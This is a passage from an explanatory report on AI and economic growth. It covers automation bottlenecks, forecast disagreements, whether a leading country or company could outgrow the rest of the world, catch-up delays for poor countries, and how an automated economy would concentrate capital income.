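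| 6.7% | 10 years | 10% |
| 21% | 3.4 years | 30% |

The formula is approximate, and the simulations start at lower growth rates, 2% and 4.2%. Still, it shows that weak links are compatible with very fast growth. Growth of 10% a year would require automating half of people's remaining tasks every ten years. That rate of automation is about four times as fast as in the slow simulation, but slow compared with what many AI researchers expect. For growth to keep accelerating, x has to keep rising.

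This reply holds only if automation continues through the hardest tasks and there are enough machines to do all the automated work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks made up 3% of the total and were never automated, growth would eventually become very slow. But on the same formula, reducing the share of tasks not yet automated from today's 19% to 3% would first make output about 14 times as large. A permanent bottleneck could therefore come after a very large boom, and might matter much less to people at the time than the boom did.

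### Physical output and GDP

Tasks that stay hard to automate, such as teaching kindergarten, can hold down growth in the whole economy without limiting steel production. In Binder's calculation, heavy industry could double every year or so while nurseries and hospitals grew slowly. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

The two measures could diverge widely. Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting each product by its share of spending, so a product counts for less as it gets cheaper. If φ is 50% in the equation, factory output doubles every year and human services stay fixed, GDP grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 3% in the fifth. After ten years, factories make 1,024 times as much as at the start, but GDP has not quite doubled.

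Coyle would not count most of that factory output as growth, because she defines economic value by how well it meets people's needs. An extra thousand tonnes of steel per person is worth little to somebody who wants a nurse. Binder counts it anyway because military power and employment depend on what an economy can build, whatever the price. A country with 1,024 times as many factories could make an enormous number of drones even if its GDP looked unremarkable. Both can be right, because Binder is measuring productive capacity rather than how well people's needs are met.

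GDP would not necessarily lag so far behind, though, because it also includes the machines and buildings that firms buy as investments. If owners kept spending most of their income on new factories, measured growth would be high too. The gap would appear only if spending shifted from machines to human services.

Binder's argument about physical output requires machines that can do every necessary job in the industrial chain, although freed workers could fill a gap for a while. It also requires somebody to want the output, or at least to want to keep investing. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists this second condition as one of five assumptions that must all hold before growth can reach double digits. The other four are fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what machines make, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of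 value, and explosive progress from automated research.

Weak links can slow down AI's benefits while speeding up harms such as cyberattacks. Charles Jones points out that if every link is essential, breaking one is enough to do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to GDP but help somebody bring down the financial system.

### Laws, habits and opposition

Even after a machine can do a job, its use takes time to spread, because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve, and people may object, as residents in the United States already have to data centres. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman on monetary policy.

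Binder expects these obstacles to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Binder also thinks firms would take on AI that can do any job much as they take on skilled workers, with far less preparation than cars or railways needed. Moll and Imas disagree with this comparison, arguing that AI is different from a million new workers joining the economy.

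Binder argues that competition would make regulation hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and there would always be a temptation to break the agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They accept that regulation could keep growth from rising tenfold, but think this would generally take lasting global coordination, which might not be feasible.

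The argument from competition holds only if at least one willing country has the chips, machine tools and security to go ahead. Most countries now lack at least one of these, and a handful of governments could cut off the supply of the chip-printing machines that only ASML makes. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce early on, and harder once other countries could make their own chips or AI needed fewer of them. Binder is probably right that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely, but a 20-year restriction would matter a great deal to everyone alive now.

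Delay also matters more to some claims than to others. Binder's claim is conditional on AI that can do all human work. Binder thinks such AI could arrive in 2030 or in 2050, and a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that uncertainty. Moll and Imas make a claim about the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080. If the technology arrived in 2035 and took another seven years to spread, both forecasts could come true.

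### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% (Shenk 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). An economy that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, and one that grows by 30% is almost 14 times as large.

Tom Cunningham (2025) collected many of these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and separated those of AI insiders from those of economists and institutions. Early examples include Goldman Sachs's March 2023 forecast of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year and a forecast of 2.8 points from three economists that May. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in Cunningham's chart expect less than 3%, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30%.

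The lowest well-known estimate, made by Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. He calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's method in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. That assumption soon failed, as AI has since proved long-open mathematical conjectures and taken over most of the coding at the leading AI companies. However, the pessimists have so far been right about American growth, which has not visibly changed.

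Economists' views have shifted since 2024. Ben Casselman of the *New York Times* reported that most still see little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but are starting to take the possibility seriously (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The economists Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline. That would roughly double American GDP in 15 years, which they consider massive.

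People inside AI companies are also less united than Cunningham's chart suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, reports a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group, including AI employees, expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Cunningham's chart mostly shows people who published a long argument for their forecast, and they probably hold stronger views than their colleagues. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which they too would expect much faster growth.

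More discussion has not brought the two sides together. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 89 successful forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5% among the forecasters and 25% among the experts. After the two groups read each other's arguments, with prizes for predicting the other group's answers, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction, but they still did not reach agreement.

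In the *Asterisk* article, a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years argues that the disagreement persists because the arguments can't settle it. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, gives infinite income under some assumptions and business as usual under others, but it doesn't show which assumptions are right. People therefore fall back on their prior beliefs, which for most of them come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

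### Observations that would separate the two views

The most useful thing to measure would be x, the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If x stayed near 2%, the slow simulation would look about right. A sustained rise past 6 or 7% would point to double-digit growth, perhaps before that growth appeared in the statistics. Nobody yet measures x well, and surveying the same firms about the same tasks every year would be far better than relying on ChatGPT's estimates of the past.

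Comparing spending on AI with its price would test how easily AI replaces other inputs. If AI's share of income keeps rising for a decade or more while its price falls, AI replaces other inputs more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume. A few years of rising spending would be weak evidence, because spending on computers also boomed in the late 1990s before their share of income fell.

Wages in the remaining jobs would show whether workers displaced by automation can fill them. If electricians' and nurses' wages rose sharply while office workers lost their jobs, the bottleneck would be real, and people would not be moving into those jobs fast enough. If displaced workers took those jobs and kept wages down, Binder's reply would look stronger.

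GDP growth will be slow to show whether hard-to-automate tasks hold growth down. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 8%, four times today's rate, and an industrial explosion that began in 2034 would not affect the bet. Electricity generation and machine tool output would be better early signs of what Binder predicts, because they could start doubling every few years while GDP growth still looked ordinary.

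## Would the leading country or company keep pulling ahead?

A country that automated first would keep pulling ahead only if its industry also grew faster than everyone else's. It would probably need more than half of the world's output, alone or with allies, and would have to stop others from copying its technology. AI companies now copy each other within months. A few months' delay would matter little in an economy that doubles every year, but could be decisive in one that doubles every month. Poor countries are more likely to fall far behind than rich industrial ones.

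### Three ways for a lead to widen

Suppose two countries can each double their number of factories every year, and one starts two years before the other. When the second country has one factory, the first has four. Eight years later, the first has 1,024 and the second has 256. The gap has grown from 3 factories to 768, but the ratio is still four to one, because a head start alone does not make the first country grow at a faster rate.

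A leading country would keep pulling ahead if it reinvested a larger share of its output than its rivals did. In the earlier example of a robot economy, a country that saves 25% of its output grows by 20% a year. One that saved 50% would grow by 45%, and its output relative to the first country's would double every 2.8 years. Higher reinvestment can help a follower as easily as a leader. If the country saving 50% started at a quarter of the other's size, it would overtake it in five and a half years.

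Growth can also rise with size, because a larger industry gains more experience and can pay for more research. A simple equation for this is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. In the table, the leader starts at 60 and the follower at 40. The leader's kY0 is 0.1, so it grows at 10% a year at first and the follower at 6.7%.

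| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower's growth is speeding up too. It reaches 60, the leader's starting size, after five years, and stays exactly five years behind for as long as the equation holds. The ratio between them widens because the leader doubles more and more times in those five years. If both economies had to stop at 600, the leader would get there in year 9 and the follower in year 14, and they would then be the same size.

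A lead in time is therefore worth more when growth is fast. The next table shows how many times larger the leader is if both countries start from the same size and double at the same steady pace.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 17 million |

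The last figure is far beyond what the Earth's energy supply would allow, so in practice the follower would begin to catch up sooner.

### The argument that one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to real countries. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow its holder complete world domination. Davidson leaves out the possibility that rivals would use force to stop the country.

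If growth is superexponential and each country relies only on itself, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99% of world output. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow by 3% a year. The smaller one is then about 14 years behind. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead will amount to seven doublings, making the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller one.

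But countries trade, and the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves and shared what they learned, the United States would fall behind. In the equation above, a bloc that started at 75 and grew by 10% in the first year would reach 750 after nine years, while a country that started at 25 would reach 36. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

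He thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold compared with everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%. The same increase would take China from 20% to two thirds.

An alliance might already be over the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output at market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, their share is well under half. Neither measure is ideal, because an industrial explosion would depend on the capacity to make machines, metals and electricity, and much of that capacity is in China.

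Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

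This reply works only if both sides lose about equally. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's to a half, 60 and 40 would become 20 and 20, and the leader would no longer have a majority. A leader that depended on foreign chip-making machines could easily lose more than its rivals.

### Copying the leader

Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others, by sale, copying, leaks or theft. Davidson finds it the hardest objection to the idea that the leader would keep pulling ahead. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can start from a working example. When OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, it published a graph showing that performance rose with computing power. Davidson thinks even this graph made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built one, called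 R1. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart a robot they have bought.

Companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American company with very capable AI could earn a great deal by selling its services to other countries. Davidson describes American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

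To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the country richer. A company that sells a robot abroad earns money from the sale, but the whole country is worse off if foreign engineers learn from the robot. A ban would also send customers to Chinese AI companies and exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson can imagine two groups trying anyway. One is a small faction that has seized control of the country. The other is an alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian rivals, perhaps by extending existing export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad.

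Members of such an alliance would have to worry that a smaller group among them would later break away. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. He replies that some would take the risk, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make binding promises. Within a single country, the government could forbid a breakaway.

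The worry is more serious for a real alliance than for 100 equal people. The United States produces 25 of the 50.5 points in Davidson's alliance, so it would need only one small partner to outgrow the others. European governments might prefer to keep trading with China and stay out of the alliance.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, or how well it would work.

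### Would a lead of a few months be enough?

Some critics think Davidson overestimates diffusion. One argued, in a discussion of the essay, that spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, a product that took foreign engineers a year to copy would by then be out of date by what used to be a century of progress. Leaks would also become rarer once AI did the secret work, because there would be no employees to recruit as spies. On this view, even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

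Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. Germany could use Chinese systems or rent American ones, and AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying. The critic answered that a rival six months behind during an intelligence explosion would have far weaker AI. Davidson agreed that such a gap might give the leader the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that German firms might then fail to keep up.

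Much of the remaining disagreement was about factories. Progress in software must eventually slow down, and followers would then get AI that was nearly as good. By then, the leader would have to own more than half of the world's useful industrial equipment. A country with 5% of the equipment would need a little over four doublings, or 19-fold growth, to reach half while everyone else stood still. Six months is enough time for that if equipment doubles every month, but far too little if it doubles every year. The critic thought very fast growth was likely enough to take seriously, while Davidson thought it was hard to know whether equipment could double in less than three months so soon.

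The estimates for an automated economy using today's production methods support Davidson's view, since they put the first doublings at about a year each. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal rival. The critic's argument holds only if new production technology, such as very small machines, arrives within months of the AI that designs it.

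They also disagreed about how much bargaining power suppliers would have. Davidson thought a company like ASML could demand a large share of the gains, because it could wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up instead. The critic expected the leading AI company to buy ASML, hire its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson thought even that would take many months, since much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection.

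### Could a single company do it?

A company could coordinate its sales much better than a country could, and it would have fewer reasons to share its technology. But it would start with almost no industry. Davidson describes a company that is first to automate AI research, buys most of the world's chips, and for a time controls nearly all of the world's AI labour. It then has to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival catches up.

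The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose the leading company buys $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before its rivals catch up. That purchase would be more than 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026. If the equipment doubles every month, the company will have $512 trillion of it after nine months, more than the whole world has today. If it doubles once a year, the company will have $1.7 trillion, and would need almost nine years to pass the rest of the world even if the rest didn't grow.

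Davidson bet against monthly doublings so soon, but later made his estimate less pessimistic. He had measured the time from when AI could first do all human work, and came to think he should measure it from after the burst of software progress that would follow. By then the company would have better AI and more experience with robots. He still calls the outcome plausible but unlikely. The government would see the factories being built and have strong security reasons to step in. Until the company had outgrown its own country, its factories would also be subject to laws the company didn't make.

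### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If industry could move into space, whoever captured the rest would have an economy far larger than today's entire world economy. Davidson sees two ways this could increase a lead.

The more speculative possibility is a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A country with 60% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy if the first arrivals could keep others out. It is unclear how they could, since a country with 40% of world output could also launch rockets and would have a strong incentive to. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, though a country that powerful might ignore it.

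The other way a lead could last is for the leader to claim most of the resources in space, which doesn't require such a race. In the first table, the follower catches up once the leader runs into a limit. But if the leader has 90% of world output when space industry becomes possible, and everyone claims resources in proportion to output, the leader gets 90% of the resources. Followers could later copy its technology but would still lack the sunlight it had already claimed, so a temporary lead would become permanent. This argument doesn't cover how a country would reach 90%.

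### What happened after the Industrial Revolution

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Britain's rise supports Davidson's threshold less than it appears to. The eightfold increase took 400 years and began more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, so machines cannot explain all of it. Britain also never came near half of world output.

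Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading. For decades it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and helped build similar machines in Rhode Island. Other countries industrialised during the 19th century. In the 20th century, Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed.

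Not every country caught up. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The figure for 1800 is rough, but a large gap has lasted for two centuries even though the steam engine was no secret. The historical pattern is closer to a growing group of rich countries than to one country outgrowing all the others.

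In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI could repeat this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The paper notes that poorer countries have been catching up for the past 25 years. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third. It also promotes the administration's policies and its stated aim of American dominance in AI. The paper doesn't forecast how far countries will diverge, and it excludes AI that can do all human work, so it doesn't test Davidson's argument.

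Some of its data are evidence against divergence. Only seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, but even Israel, the last of the seven, has a model just 11 months behind the leader. The United States accounts for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, though low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

### How far followers trail in AI

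The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American, so the lag between them is a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

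These delays have not clearly grown or shrunk. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that only one American model scored higher than Kimi on another index when Kimi launched.

Other tests show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average delay at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. It lists longer delays of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. American companies also have stronger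 models that they haven't released, so the real delay is probably longer than any of these.

If the leaders speed up, followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the earlier trend of about 15 points a year, four months would have been worth only 5 points. Both figures are averages over a few model releases, so the difference could be noise, but it is what one would expect if the leaders were speeding up.

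American companies and security agencies have tried to stop distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Chinese developers then released no flagship model for more than two months, and that some observers concluded they had depended on copying. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October suggests that they can progress without distillation, though its developer, Moonshot, could have collected useful data before the defences tightened. The longer-term effect is uncertain. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that distillation defences and export controls could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

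### American chips and Chinese factories

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers still train almost all their models on American hardware, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The controls have therefore not cut China off, and Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones. China might have caught up completely without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed.

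Chips may also matter more than how long followers take to match the leader's models. A copied model still needs hardware to run on. If two countries have equally good AI and one has three times as many chips, it can run about three times as many AI workers. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, nearly three times as much as all other countries combined. That estimate comes from a dataset covering only 10% to 20% of the total, so the true share could be quite different.

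Investment is harder to compare, because private funding alone overstates the American lead. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, but the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025.

China has the advantage in physical production, and it leads in industrial and humanoid robots. Davidson thinks China could come to produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if building advanced AI required a huge industrial expansion.

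Having more factories can make up for getting the technology later, but how much later depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every year, starting with twice as many factories is equivalent to starting a year earlier. China could then get the necessary AI a year late and still catch up, if its relevant industries were twice the size of America's. If industry doubles every three months, the same factories would make up for a delay of only three months. So the slower industry grows, the more an advantage in factories matters relative to a lead in AI. The first doublings would probably be slow, so American AI companies would have good reason to work with factories in other countries, which would spread the technology faster.

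### Countries without factories or capital

The spread of technology does little for a country that can't afford the machines. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. An employer in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, would save $15,000 a year by using the robot. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, would lose $48,000. If robot costs halved every three years, the employer in Lilongwe would break even after about 14 years. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and often lack reliable electricity.

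Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, shows how falling machine costs can produce a constant delay between rich and poor countries:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times more expensive machines are, relative to labour, in developing countries than in the leading economies. If the disadvantage is tenfold and costs halve every three years, the delay is ten years. In the main scenario, which uses that figure, machines take over all remaining work in rich countries during a 15-year transition, and growth there rises to 18% a year. Developing countries follow the same path ten years later.

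At the end of 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the ten-year delay. The head-start arithmetic gives the same answer. If growth would otherwise be about 2% a year, full automation adds 16 percentage points, and getting that increase ten years late lowers income by a factor of e^(10 × 0.16), or about 5. Each year cut from the delay would be worth about $43 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

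Those figures depend on robots that can do most physical work. If AI automated only office work, Coefficient Giving expects a smaller gap, because poor countries could specialise in manual work for export. The ten-year figure is also a guess, based partly on older technologies. The internet, computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

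The delay could also be permanent. Many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. Most of those that caught up began by using low wages to win export manufacturing, then invested the earnings. Robots could take over that work before other poor countries can do the same. Countries with minerals or energy could sell those instead, but many poor countries have little of either.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the gap could close later if growth came to depend mainly on ideas that anyone can copy. It would close more slowly if growth kept depending on machines, because a country that copies a design for free still has to pay for the machines.

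## Who would own the gains of an automated economy?

Most of the income of a fully automated economy would go to whoever owned the machines. Wages could rise or fall, but they would be a shrinking share of total income. People who started with more capital and saved more of their income would grow richer relative to everyone else. Competition between AI companies would affect which owners gained most, but it would not return that income to workers. Labour's share of American income is already at a record low, though most of the fall came before modern AI.

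### A smaller share of a larger income

In the standard growth equation, the labour share, or the fraction of national income that people earn by working, stays at about two thirds however much capital there is. Trammell and Korinek show what changes if a machine can do exactly the same jobs as a worker:

Y = AK + BL

If each of K machines produces A a year and each of L workers produces B, total output is AK + BL. Workers earn BL in total, so the labour share is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as machines multiply. Each worker's wage stays at B while total income grows.

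If people remain relatively better at some jobs, wages rise as machines become plentiful because human labor becomes more valuable. The table compares the two cases for a fixed number of workers. The second uses an elasticity of substitution of 2, so machines replace people easily but not perfectly.

| Number of machines | Labour share, perfect substitutes | Wages | Labour share, elasticity of 2 | Wages |
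|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 50.5 |

Wages could also fall. If robots improve quickly, owners will put more of their capital into robots and leave workers with less equipment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a capital share of one third, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. Wages also fall if robots replace workers perfectly, land is limited and only machines improve, because robots compete with people for land. In Farboodi and colleagues' data model, full automation makes wages rise at first and then stagnate, because machines take over tasks just fast enough to cancel the gains from higher productivity.

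People might keep paying for some work because a human does it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high. Someone with warehouses full of food, clothes and cars might prefer one concert ticket to twice as much of everything else, and musicians can't be mass-produced as robots can. Trammell still expects the labour share to approach zero. Human work would compete for spending with beaches and other land, which would also stay scarce, and with things people buy to outdo a rival, such as weapons and lawyers. A concert also takes up an evening that the listener could spend on better entertainment made by machines. It is unclear how much demand for human work would remain, and much of it could go to a few stars.

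### How unequal saving compounds

Suppose two people each own $1 million of machines that earn 20% a year after depreciation. One saves 80% of this income, so her wealth grows by 16% a year. The other saves 20%, so his grows by 4%. After twenty years she has $19.5 million and he has $2.2 million, so she is about nine times as rich. He spends four times as much as she does at first, but after 13 years she spends more than he does while still saving 80% of her income. If the machines earned 5% instead, she would be only 1.8 times as rich as he is after twenty years.

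The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate in this way unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. While people did the work, capital had diminishing returns, so as the rich accumulated more of it, its return fell and wages rose. Most studies find that capital has not replaced labour easily enough for Piketty's mechanism to work. Full automation would remove those diminishing returns, and nothing in the economy would then correct the concentration of wealth.

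Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal than wealth, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, which contributes little to an automated economy. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

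Rich people can also earn higher returns, because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large private investors. Today some of the gains from new companies go to founders who did not start out rich. If AI systems replaced human founders, those gains would go to the systems' owners instead.

### What the critics dispute

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share could stop at 60% or 70% rather than approach 100%. For it to approach 100% without labour becoming worthless, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour for ever, so new machines would always have to earn more than savers require. Savers want perhaps 3% to 5% a year for postponing their spending, plus enough to cover the value their machines lose. Rapid progress raises this required return by making machines obsolete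 sooner. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, they have to earn at least 33%.

By Binder's estimate, that hurdle is not very high for an automated economy. American industry could grow by 59% a year after replacing worn-out equipment, and in von Neumann's model the interest rate equals the growth rate. If obsolescence reduced returns by another 20 to 30 percentage points, investors would still earn about 30% to 40%. Returns might fall later as land or energy ran short, so Albrecht could be right about the very long run. But wealth could become extremely concentrated well before then, and the effect would be much the same if labour's share of income settled at 5% instead of falling to zero.

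Other critics question whether redistribution is important or whether people will own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz surveys several of these replies, including the investor Garry Tan's argument that open markets would serve people better than redistribution. Mowshowitz answers that falling prices don't help somebody who has neither wages nor capital. His own objection is that AI systems allowed to own property would probably invest better than people and end up with most of it. This follows from Trammell and Patel's own reasoning that the most patient and skilful investors eventually own nearly everything, though they assume those investors are human.

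### Which companies would keep the profits

Training a leading AI model costs far more than answering one more question with it, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost over more sales than a small rival can. Customers may also supply data that improves the model, which then attracts more customers. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar process among tasks. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, machines concentrate in the tasks with the most data, which then generate even more. A company that already held the data for those tasks would have an advantage.

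In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib doubt that either advantage will last. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters less now, because companies improve their models mainly by letting them practise on problems in virtual environments. Customer data could become important again if models need recordings of people at work to learn particular jobs.

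When several companies sell nearly identical models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur calculate that if competition held profit margins to 5%, recovering that money over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. They expect AI companies to look for higher margins in products that customers find hard to leave, such as an AI worker that has learned how a whole firm operates.

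Suppliers of scarce inputs may do better than the companies that train models. Narayanan and Kapur note that chip manufacturing has avoided the thin margins common in infrastructure because the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. AI companies that compete for the same chips and electricity pay much of their revenue to the owners of chip factories and power plants. Narayanan and Kapur think the present shortage of computing power is temporary, but it could return whenever demand for AI grows faster than factories can expand.

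Competition removes extra profits but leaves the ordinary return on capital. If machines earn 20% a year throughout the economy, a company in a perfectly competitive market still has to pay its investors about 20%, or they will invest elsewhere. Differences in saving therefore compound even if no company has a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but thin margins, and reduce inequality. They could be right about the companies that develop models even if income from all capital became more concentrated.

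*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a possible "double harm" to people who lose their jobs to AI. Cheap AI first lowers their real wages, and a dominant AI supplier can then lower them again by raising its prices.

### How concentrated wealth could pay for more AI

The May 2026 version of Caballero's *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2025) models a feedback loop between automation and saving. In the model, workers spend all their wages, while owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. As AI takes over workers' tasks, income moves from workers to owners, so total saving rises. The extra saving lowers the return that investors require, which supports high share prices, and those prices make it worthwhile to build more AI.

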